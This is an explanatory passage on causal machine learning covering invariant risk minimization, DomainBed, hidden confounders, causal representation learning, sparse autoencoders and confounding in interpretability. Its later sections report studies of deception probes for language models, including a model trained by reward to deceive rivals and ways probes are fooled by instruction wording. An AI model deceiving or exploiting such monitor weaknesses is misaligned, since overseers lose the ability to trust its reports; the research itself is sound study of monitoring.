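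Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved a general version of this result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume that the input is a linear mixture of normally distributed features, some with a fixed relation to the label and d others whose relation varies between environments. With more than d environments, the solution to the IRM objective ignores the varying features, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer, the solution uses them, provided that the environments' average shifts are linearly independent. This solution is more accurate in training than the best rule based on the fixed features, so minimizing the objective leads to the wrong solution. Photographs probably have far more spurious features than a typical dataset has sources to use as environments.

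If the input is a nonlinear function of the features, as pixels are, even many environments may not be enough to isolate the causal features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input resembles the training environments, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary network. Almost all the training data meet that condition, so the predictor's penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, the predictor behaves like an ordinary network on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

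This theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective scores it almost the same as the right one, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The failure also requires a test environment unlike the training ones, but people want IRM for those cases. Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that they couldn't prove a guarantee for nonlinear data.

### A zero penalty without a stable relation

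Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which can occur with only one spurious feature. They changed the percentages in Colored MNIST so that the digit matches the label 90% of the time, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Their calculation assumes unlimited data and a network that recognises the digits perfectly. The predictor with the lowest error among those with zero penalty then gives these outputs when the digit indicates +1:

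| | Output | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour also indicates +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Colour indicates −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The average labels differ between environments, so the relation isn't stable. The predictor still has zero penalty because its outputs are slightly too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they disagree. Scaling both outputs up would reduce the loss in one case and increase it in the other, and these effects cancel exactly in both environments. The IRMv1 penalty only measures how scaling all outputs together changes the loss, so it doesn't detect the instability.

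When the colour matches the label only 10% of the time, this predictor's error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor based on the digit alone. Adding environments doesn't necessarily help, because the same predictor is still chosen however many are added, as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. The original, stricter condition would rule it out with only two environments. In experiments with real networks, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training on this task, but no worse.

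The condition can also be too strict for real data. Sampling noise makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so a useful predictor may not be able to satisfy the condition exactly. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, after changing the percentages by about half a point or less, the only predictor that still met the condition was one that always outputs zero.

Later penalties avoid some of these failures. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tested an alternative on two versions of Colored MNIST. On one version, the alternative had a test error of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for a model that couldn't use the colour. The better of two IRMv1 implementations had an error of 0.47, and the other had 0.69, the same as a model that always answers "50%". Rosenfeld and colleagues had shown that their theorems also apply to several earlier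 alternatives, so good results on Colored MNIST don't guarantee much about harder data.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several environments. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one environment for testing, and used three different methods to choose the hyperparameters.

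| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

However Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings, no method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Ordinary training also outperformed previously published results for specialised methods on four common datasets. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

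IRM had a clear advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when researchers used data from the test environment to choose its settings. New images from the training environments have the same misleading colours, so choosing settings by performance on those images favours networks that use colour. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a different coloured version of MNIST and found no improvement over ordinary training, although a network that saw only greyscale images did the task perfectly.

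DomainBed is good evidence that IRM doesn't generally improve image classifiers. It is less informative about spurious correlations that reverse, because Colored MNIST is the only one of its seven datasets designed to have them. In the others, the environments differ mostly in how the pictures look, such as cartoons versus photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether these are the right datasets and suggest medical images from different hospitals as an alternative.

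*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) also defends specialised methods. It suggests that their penalties make networks fit the training data too poorly, and proposes minimising the penalty only among the models that fit best. This makes sense if several models fit equally well. But in Colored MNIST, a rule that uses colour fits the training data better than one that ignores it, so this approach could exclude the rule we want.

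### Causal features in ordinary tables

All of these methods have to find the stable features first, so they may fail only because they found the wrong ones. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 prediction tasks based on tables of personal data, covering health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Each table came with several domains, which are what this section calls environments.

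For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the columns. For diabetes, the "causal" features included education and former smoking. The "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Hypertension was "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes is a cause of it.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. The larger set of arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal set in every task. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features. IRM and similar methods never did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers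 tried it.

These results count against the common advice that dropping non-causal columns makes predictions more reliable in new settings. As Nastl and Hardt note, they don't refute the theory that a predictor based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other features can change by any amount. Under a mild shift, a predictor that also uses non-causal features can do better. In the clinic example, the variance of the thermometer's noise would have to rise from 1 to more than 6 before exposure alone predicted better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

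The causal labels are uncertain too. The strict selection probably left out some real causes, and others may not have been in the tables. In seven tasks, models trained on only the causal features mostly predicted the more common answer for everyone, so these features contained little usable information.

To check whether mistakes in the labels could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt added or removed one feature at a time and tested 500 random subsets of the features per task. Hardly any subset did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, and they left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause. A few wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but these checks can't make up for causes that nobody recorded.

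Causal methods may do better on other data. Nastl and Hardt cite promising earlier results on photographs of wild animals and on predicting hospital deaths after a hospital changed its information system. Much like the broken thermometer, a new information system can change how staff record data without changing the patients' health.

### When a hidden confounder changes too

In some data, even the right feature's relation to the label changes between environments. Suppose that, at both hospitals in the original X-ray example, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a shadow on the lungs. At hospital A, where 40% of patients are ill, a patient with a shadow has an 86% chance of being ill. At hospital B, where 10% are ill, the chance is 50%. A method that looks for stable relations would therefore reject the shadow as well as the scanner mark.

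The shadow is an effect of the illness, but the same problem can arise with a direct cause. Suppose that people with more immunity take more risks, so they are exposed to more virus but become less ill. Nobody records immunity, and everyone in a region has the same level:

severity = 20 + exposure − 2 × immunity

| Region | Immunity | Average exposure | Average severity | Severity at an exposure of 10 |
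|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

In every region, each additional unit of exposure makes illness one unit more severe. But the severity at a given exposure differs between regions, so invariant causal prediction would reject exposure as the only cause. If exposure varies little within regions, a model trained on the pooled data would predict milder illness at higher exposure. The relation that is stable across regions involves both exposure and immunity, but the data don't include immunity.

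Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated a case like this. Ordinary training learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM and two other methods designed for new environments. Telling the model something about the environment can help. In the example, average exposure is always 5 more than immunity, so

severity = 30 + exposure − 2 × average exposure in the region

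A model that uses the regional average can therefore learn the correct effect of exposure. This adjustment by proxy works in a new region only if average exposure still indicates immunity there.

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders explain Nastl and Hardt's results. A column that doesn't cause the label may still carry information about a confounder, so removing it can make predictions worse. On a set of real tabular datasets, boosted decision trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains with only the causal features and 77.0% with all features. IRM reached 64.9% with all features, but the comparison averaged results over random hyperparameter settings, which puts IRM at a disadvantage because it depends so much on λ.

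The evidence that hidden confounders caused the shifts in these tables is indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured changes in how the features relate to the label. A hidden confounder would produce such changes, but so would a change in the rule that determines the label, such as food stamp eligibility rules that differ between states. *When Shifts Happen*, their 2026 presentation of the work, still attributes the shifts to hidden confounding.

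The two kinds of shift require opposite choices. An engineer should drop the temperature reading if the thermometer may break, but keep every column that gives a clue to immunity if immunity may differ. Training environments help with this decision only if they already include the kind of shift that will occur at the next clinic.

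## Can the true underlying variables be recovered from a representation?

The methods in the previous section search for stable features in raw pixels but provide no way to check whether those features are the right ones. A more ambitious approach is to first recover the variables that produced the data, such as the state of the lungs and the strength of the scanner mark, each in its own coordinate. An analyst could then treat those coordinates like columns in a table. Recovering the variables is impossible without further assumptions, however much data there is.

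### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose that X-rays from one hospital depend on two independent variables, the severity of the illness, s₁, and the strength of the scanner mark, s₂. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

v = (s₂ − s₁) / √2

The variables u and v each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of s₂ minus half the variance of s₁, which is zero. Because u and v are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, so they have the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. For any network that generates images from s₁ and s₂, another network can take u and v, rotate them back and generate the same images equally often, so we cannot tell from images alone, however many we have, which network has the right variables.

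Changing a single variable has different effects in the two networks. Reversing the rotation gives s₁ = (u − v)/√2 and s₂ = (u + v)/√2, so raising u by 1 while holding v fixed raises both the illness and the mark by about 0.71. An engineer who mistakes u for "illness" and raises it will also strengthen the mark.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Holding u and v fixed also holds s₁ and s₂ fixed, so back-door adjustment gives the same answer with either pair. A linear classifier can also predict equally well from either pair. The ambiguity causes trouble when someone wants to name one variable, discard it or change it alone.

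Statisticians have known about this problem for decades from factor analysis, which explains many measurements with a few hidden factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that popular generative networks, including variational autoencoders, usually start from Gaussian hidden variables and so have the same problem.

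Gaussian variables are a special case because rotation doesn't change their joint distribution. If s₁ and s₂ were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values would fill a square, and the rotated values u and v would fill a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where u is largest, v can only be 0, so u and v are not independent and the rotation is detectable. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence. If the measurements are an invertible linear mixture of independent variables, at most one of which is Gaussian, ICA can recover all the variables, but not their order or scale.

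### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixels are a nonlinear mixture of illness and scanner settings, and independence is not enough to recover the variables behind a nonlinear mixture, whatever their distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this with a construction by Darmois from 1952. It keeps the brightness of one pixel and replaces the brightness of a second with its percentile among all images that have the same first pixel. Within each of these groups, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of the first pixel. The two new variables also determine both original pixels. If independence were the test, the first pixel would count as a true underlying variable, and so would almost any combination of pixels used in its place.

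Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentangled representations, in which each coordinate responds to only one underlying variable. Suppose there are at least two underlying variables, z, which are independent and have a probability density. Then there are infinitely many reversible transformations f with both of these properties:

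- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, a small change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z).

For any model that generates images from z, another model generates the same images from f(z), and a representation that disentangles one model's variables entangles the other's. A method that uses only the images can't determine which model is true.

The theorem implies that no method can be guaranteed to work on unlabelled images from every source, but a method may still succeed on data with some special structure if its assumptions match that structure. The theorem covers only independent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

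Existing methods might still have suitable assumptions built in. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images with known underlying variables. The settings and random starting values seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the variables well, but they found no reliable way to identify those models without the true labels. Rissanen and Marttinen had the same difficulty with the CEVAE.

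### What counts as recovery

Joshi and colleagues describe causal representation learning as a search for assumptions under which the data determine how to reverse the mixing function, the unknown function that turns latent (unobserved) variables into observations. Unlike in independent component analysis (ICA), the latent variables may cause one another, and some methods also try to identify which ones cause which.

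Researchers usually aim to recover the variables up to reordering and rescaling. The third coordinate might be the severity of the illness multiplied by −3, and someone would have to inspect examples to find out that it represents illness. Recovering the variables in this form is still enough to change the illness without changing the mark.

Many guarantees are weaker. When the mixing is nonlinear, methods typically recover an unknown function of each latent, not the latent itself. In the simplest models of one kind, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues, only the squares of the latents can be recovered, so −2 looks the same as 2. Other theorems guarantee only that a group of latents can be recovered as a block, without separating its members.

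### What extra evidence buys

Each known solution adds evidence that fits the true variables but not the rotated ones. One kind of evidence is an auxiliary label, such as the hospital each image came from. Suppose images also come from a second hospital, where the severity of illness has a variance of 4 and the mark still has a variance of 1. The covariance of u and v there is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, a correlation of −0.6. Anyone who knows which images came from which hospital can see that u and v are not independent at the second one, and can reject them as the true variables. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotation would have been undetectable, so the label has to affect the variables differently. The order of frames in a video can serve a similar purpose, because independent variables should also stay independent across time lags.

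Intervening on a single latent is a more direct way to identify the true variables. If a technician removes the mark from every image, s₂ becomes 0 and s₁ varies as before. In the rotated coordinates, u becomes s₁/√2 and v becomes −s₁/√2, so this one action changes both coordinates and makes v equal to −u.

Paired samples are useful for what they share or for how they differ. An X-ray and a blood test from the same patient both depend on the illness, but only the X-ray depends on the mark. If two samples differ in only a few latents, sparsity helps identify the right coordinates, because only a few entries change in those coordinates.

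Some of these results require quite restrictive conditions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes what the methods in the second and third rows below require.

| Extra evidence | Main conditions | What the theory recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Known time segments or other labels | Independent latents whose distributions change enough between segments | Each latent, up to an unknown function of that latent |
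| Two views of the same case | Smooth, reversible mixing for each view | The latents that both views share, as one block |
| An intervention on each latent | Linear effects between latents, Gaussian noise, and mixing without random noise | Each latent and the arrows between them |
| Pairs in which only some latents change | Linear mixing, and any two latents sometimes change separately | Each latent that changes, up to order and scale |

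The approach in the third row recovers the most, but it requires experimental data that ordinary training sets don't contain. For example, there is no version of the web in which only the writers' ages were changed. Two views are much easier to get, but two X-rays of the same patient from the same scanner share both the illness and the mark, so the recovered block would still mix them.

### Latents with a hidden common cause

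Assuming independent latents is risky when the data have unobserved confounders. Suppose someone pools X-rays from two hospitals without recording where they came from, and the hospital makes illness and mark correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that both are still jointly Gaussian with variance 1. The covariance of u and v is again (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so these rotated variables are independent even though the true ones are correlated. A method that searches for independent coordinates will therefore return u and v instead of illness and mark. An unobserved confounder can thus cause a representation to be entangled.

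Some theorems avoid this by allowing dependent latents. The two-view result holds for any smooth distribution in which practically every combination of latent values is possible, so the latents may share a hidden cause. This condition is much like overlap. The result for pairs, in the last row of the table, also allows statistical dependence.

Neither result recovers the hidden cause. Even if a model recovered the illness and the mark perfectly, the unrecorded hospital would still confound the relation between them.

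### A test with a lamp and two filters

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that they generate to fit the method's assumptions. Gamella and colleagues instead used a physical device, a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs are the latents, and the images and sensor readings are the observations.

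The optics are simple enough for a small neural network to imitate the camera images convincingly. A network trained with the correct answers could also recover all five inputs from new images, so the images contained the necessary information. The researchers chose the inputs to fit each method's assumptions about the latents, so only the real optics remained untested. They also ran each method on simulated images and sensor readings without random noise.

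The first method needs an intervention on each latent, and it received 10,000 images from each of six environments. Its score was the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true variable with a learned coordinate and averages the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.891 on the simulated images but only 0.285 on the real ones, where it also produced very different causal diagrams depending on its random starting values. It assumes that the same inputs always give exactly the same image, but the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that this noise makes the method fail.

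The second method compares views. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera images and light-sensor readings, but failed to recover a filter's angle from the images and a sensor that measures that angle almost perfectly. The part that processed the sensor readings worked, but the part that processed the images didn't learn the angle, even though the same architecture could learn it from labelled examples.

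The third method learns from changes over time and from a record of which input the computer has just altered. It failed on both the real and the simulated data. The learned coordinates assigned to an input explained on average 9% of that input's variance on real data and 12% on simulated data. The method's developers had chosen between trained models using a step that required knowing the true latents, so the researchers left that step out.

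The theorems behind these methods assume unlimited data and perfect training. Gamella and colleagues couldn't tell whether the second and third methods failed because of the optics, the training, the architecture or the number of samples. They had searched many settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods. One device, with a lamp and two filters, can't represent every application, but these methods are meant for much messier systems.

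### Why a sparse autoencoder's features are not unique

In a language model, the observations are a layer's activations and the latents are concepts such as tense or sentiment. Because of superposition, a layer may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

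reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for using many entries)

A low reconstruction error shows only that the entries together preserve the information in the activations. In the rotation example, u and v reconstruct every image as well as s₁ and s₂ do. The penalty rules out many alternatives, but it may favour the wrong one.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, can reconstruct the representation of any coloured shape using two entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square" or "red circle", does so equally well using only one. The second dictionary is sparser, so training favours it if the dictionary is large enough. Increasing its "blue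 square" entry would change colour and shape together.

Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries. They then inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The reconstruction improved if an entry added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse if the smaller dictionary already contained something similar, which was then counted twice. The similarity between an entry's direction and its nearest match in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well whether the reconstruction would improve or get worse.

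Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

Large dictionaries contain merged entries, so always using the largest one available would not solve the problem. The researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary to break them down further. An entry for Albert Einstein combined smaller ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. The 2,304 smaller entries explained about 55% of the variance in the large dictionary, so a good deal of it did not break down this way.

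Two dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of their entries, so the features are not arbitrary. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are the true ones, because every run could learn "blue square" for the same reason. The fact that features make sense to people isn't conclusive evidence either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained networks with random weights. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. They studied only two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries.

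### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies sparsity to the difference between two texts' activations, because two texts differ in far fewer concepts than they contain. For example, descriptions of a pink matte frame and a grey metallic frame differ in colour and texture but refer to the same kind of object.

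An encoder r turns the difference in activations, δ, into a list of concept changes, and a decoder q turns the list back into a difference:

minimise the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², where r(δ) has at most β nonzero entries on average

The researchers prove that this recovers the concept changes under four conditions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. Different combinations of concept changes produce different changes in the activations. This requires at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts.
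3. The changes in the data are varied enough that no concept's change is always a fixed combination of the others' changes.
4. For any two changing concepts, some pairs of texts change the first but not the second. When concepts change, the amounts also vary continuously.

If β equals the true average number of changes and the list has one entry for each changing concept, every optimal solution gives the true concept changes up to order and scale. The decoder then gives a direction for each concept, and adding that direction to the activations changes only that concept.

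The limit on nonzero entries can rule out coordinates that mix concepts. Suppose a third of the pairs change only the tense, a third change only the sentiment, and a third change both. The average number of changes is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, changing either tense or sentiment alone alters both entries, so the average rises to 2 and exceeds the limit. If tense and sentiment always changed together, the average would be 2 in both coordinate systems and the method couldn't distinguish them. Concepts don't have to change one at a time, however. With three concepts, pairs that change two of them can be enough, as long as every combination of two occurs.

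Real text doesn't meet these conditions exactly. Nobody knows the number of concepts or the right value of β. A concept that is either present or absent changes by a fixed amount, which violates the last condition as stated. The method also uses the sum of the entries' sizes instead of the count of nonzero entries, because a count is hard to optimise.

The method was tested on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The table gives mean correlation coefficients, as in the optical test. Gemma Scope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on a large amount of text. The probes used the concept labels.

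| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large gain in the first row comes from simple artificial data in which each pair changed only one of the two concepts, so the pairs already separated the two. On the other datasets, the gains over Gemma Scope were small, and for biographies the difference was well within the variation between runs. Probes did better on all four datasets, so the method is mainly useful when there are no labels.

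In one test, Joshi and colleagues recovered a direction for switching from English to French using words related to occupations, and it also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on the household-object words.

### Known concepts that correlate

If two concepts often occur together in the training text, a method might learn one feature for both. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with about 380,000 artificial sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder and probe on the activations of two small language models.

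Probes' scores were steady until the correlation passed 0.5, then fell, but stayed above those of the sparse autoencoders up to about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders scored lower but held steady up to a correlation of 1.0. The result at 1.0 calls for some caution, since Mueller and colleagues also say that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

Most of the sparse autoencoders' features responded to only one concept, but it generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible. By these measures, the autoencoders had largely separated the concepts, although not into single coordinates.

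For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated with it most, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. The target usually changed in the intended direction, but many other concepts changed too. They divided the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on values of the other concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. Each sum covers seven to nine values, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect, but a typical one was smaller.

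Changing two features at once had almost exactly the same effect as adding up their separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from features interfering with one another. A feature could respond to only one concept in the input and still affect several concepts when changed. The sentences were simple and the setting of five times the normal maximum was extreme, so the side effects may differ in size in ordinary use. Even so, nothing in the correlations had indicated that they would occur.

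## If every activation can be seen, why is confounding still a problem inside a network?

Confounding became a problem in the X-ray example when someone deleted the hospital column. A trained network has no such missing data, because a researcher can record every activation for any input. The network's code also shows which earlier activations each one depends on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and its distribution of inputs as a structural causal model whose diagram is the network's computation graph.

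Being able to see every activation is an advantage over medicine or economics. Researchers know the causal graph, and no unrecorded variable can affect two activations at once. They can also intervene on any activation, so they don't need instrumental variables or proxies. But confounding can still mislead them if they read activations without changing them, or if they ask about concepts such as refusal, sentiment or honesty, which are not variables in the graph.

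### The input is a common cause of every activation

Two activations can correlate even if neither affects the other, because both depend on the input. Suppose a small network reads a number x, computes two activations, A = x and B = 2x, and always outputs 3x. Three different rules for the output fit these records:

| Rule | Output when x = 1 | Output when x = 2 | Output when x = 2 and we set B to 0 |
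|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5B | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| A + B | 3 | 6 | 2 |

To adjust for the input, we would have to compare runs with the same x but different values of B. No such runs exist, because B is 4 whenever x is 2. The input determines every activation, so there is no overlap, however many runs we record. We can distinguish the rules only by the last column, which comes from an intervention.

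Adjusting for less than the whole input is not much easier. To hold the other activations in B's layer fixed while B varies in a large network, we would need two prompts that give the same values for thousands of activations and a different value only for B. If we compare prompts that are only similar, we have to decide which differences to ignore, as with the X-rays.

Anyone who has the network can avoid this kind of confounding for a single activation like B by setting it to 0 and looking at the output. Doing this for a concept is harder, because they first have to work out which activations encode it.

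### What a refusal experiment can establish

Suppose a language model refuses all harmful requests and no others. A researcher collects 100 harmful prompts, 90 of which mention a weapon, and 100 harmless ones, 10 of which do. One layer encodes whether the prompt mentions a weapon, but this encoding doesn't affect whether the model refuses. A probe that reads the encoding still predicts refusal correctly for 180 of the 200 prompts.

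In their refusal example, Joshi and colleagues conclude that a successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer, not that the layer represents or computes it. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The researcher has recorded the numbers that encode this concept but may not have recognised what they mean. If someone labels the prompts as harmful or harmless, adjusting for harmfulness works, because mentioning a weapon makes no difference to refusal within each group. However, researchers can adjust this way only for confounders that someone has thought to label.

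Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. If the researcher overwrites the weapon encoding and the model refuses as often as before, refusal on these prompts didn't depend on that encoding. If editing some other activations does induce refusal, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The edit may also have changed several concepts, as edits to sparse autoencoder features did in Mueller and colleagues' experiments.

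The researcher may also want to know why one particular jailbreak worked, which is a counterfactual question. Unlike with the coin toss, the researcher can test the answer by running the same prompt again with one activation changed and any random choices kept the same. If the network then refuses, the change would have prevented this jailbreak. But a change that makes the network refuse everything would also pass this test, without showing why the jailbreak worked. Applying the result to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables affect each other.

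### Prompt sets that differ in more than one way

Researchers usually look for an encoding of honesty by comparing activations from honest and dishonest answers. If the two sets also differ in length, topic or wording, a probe may detect that difference instead of honesty.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. The researchers used questions that Llama 3.3 70B answers correctly by default but incorrectly when told to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes did fairly well when each answer came with the instructions that had produced it, but in that test the instructions alone reveal which answers are false. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the character's instructions also preceded the true answers.

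Another test made the correct answer conflict with the instructions. The model received a sum and a required format, with the correct answer in the wrong format and an incorrect answer in the right one. For example, if the instructions asked for square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 were (13) and [11]. As in the pneumonia study, the scores below measure ranking. Here they measure how well true answers rank above false ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

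| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Only the false answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe in the third row was trained on pairs with identical instructions, which probably explains why its score stayed high in the second test. Yet it almost always ranked a false answer that followed the instructions above a true answer that didn't. The researchers' own probe, in the last row, was trained on data that included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so following the instructions did not always mean answering truthfully.

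This remedy works for confounders that researchers have identified, but others probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known confounders, including the one for obedience. But when true and false answers had the same character instructions, it scored only 0.171.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in the performance of deception probes, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. The paper interprets this to mean that the probes detect patterns of intent, but the same result could arise if they partly detect the wording of the instructions.

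Overlap also fails when two labels agree on every training example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could have learned either one, and more of these conversations would not show which.

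With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. One such probe scored 0.006 at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals, for a model that had learned through rewards to deceive them. This low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from rivals, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it.

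Good results on familiar data don't rule out this problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

### Information that a network encodes but doesn't use

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept doesn't show that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of BERT, an early language model, when all the model's weights were random. Those activations still carry information about the words in a review, so a probe can use them to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

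Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the activations to see whether the network needs it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Erase the directions that the probe uses.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common answer.
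4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how its predictions change.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT. BERT normally identified about 94% of the words in their texts. As a control, they also erased the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
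| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

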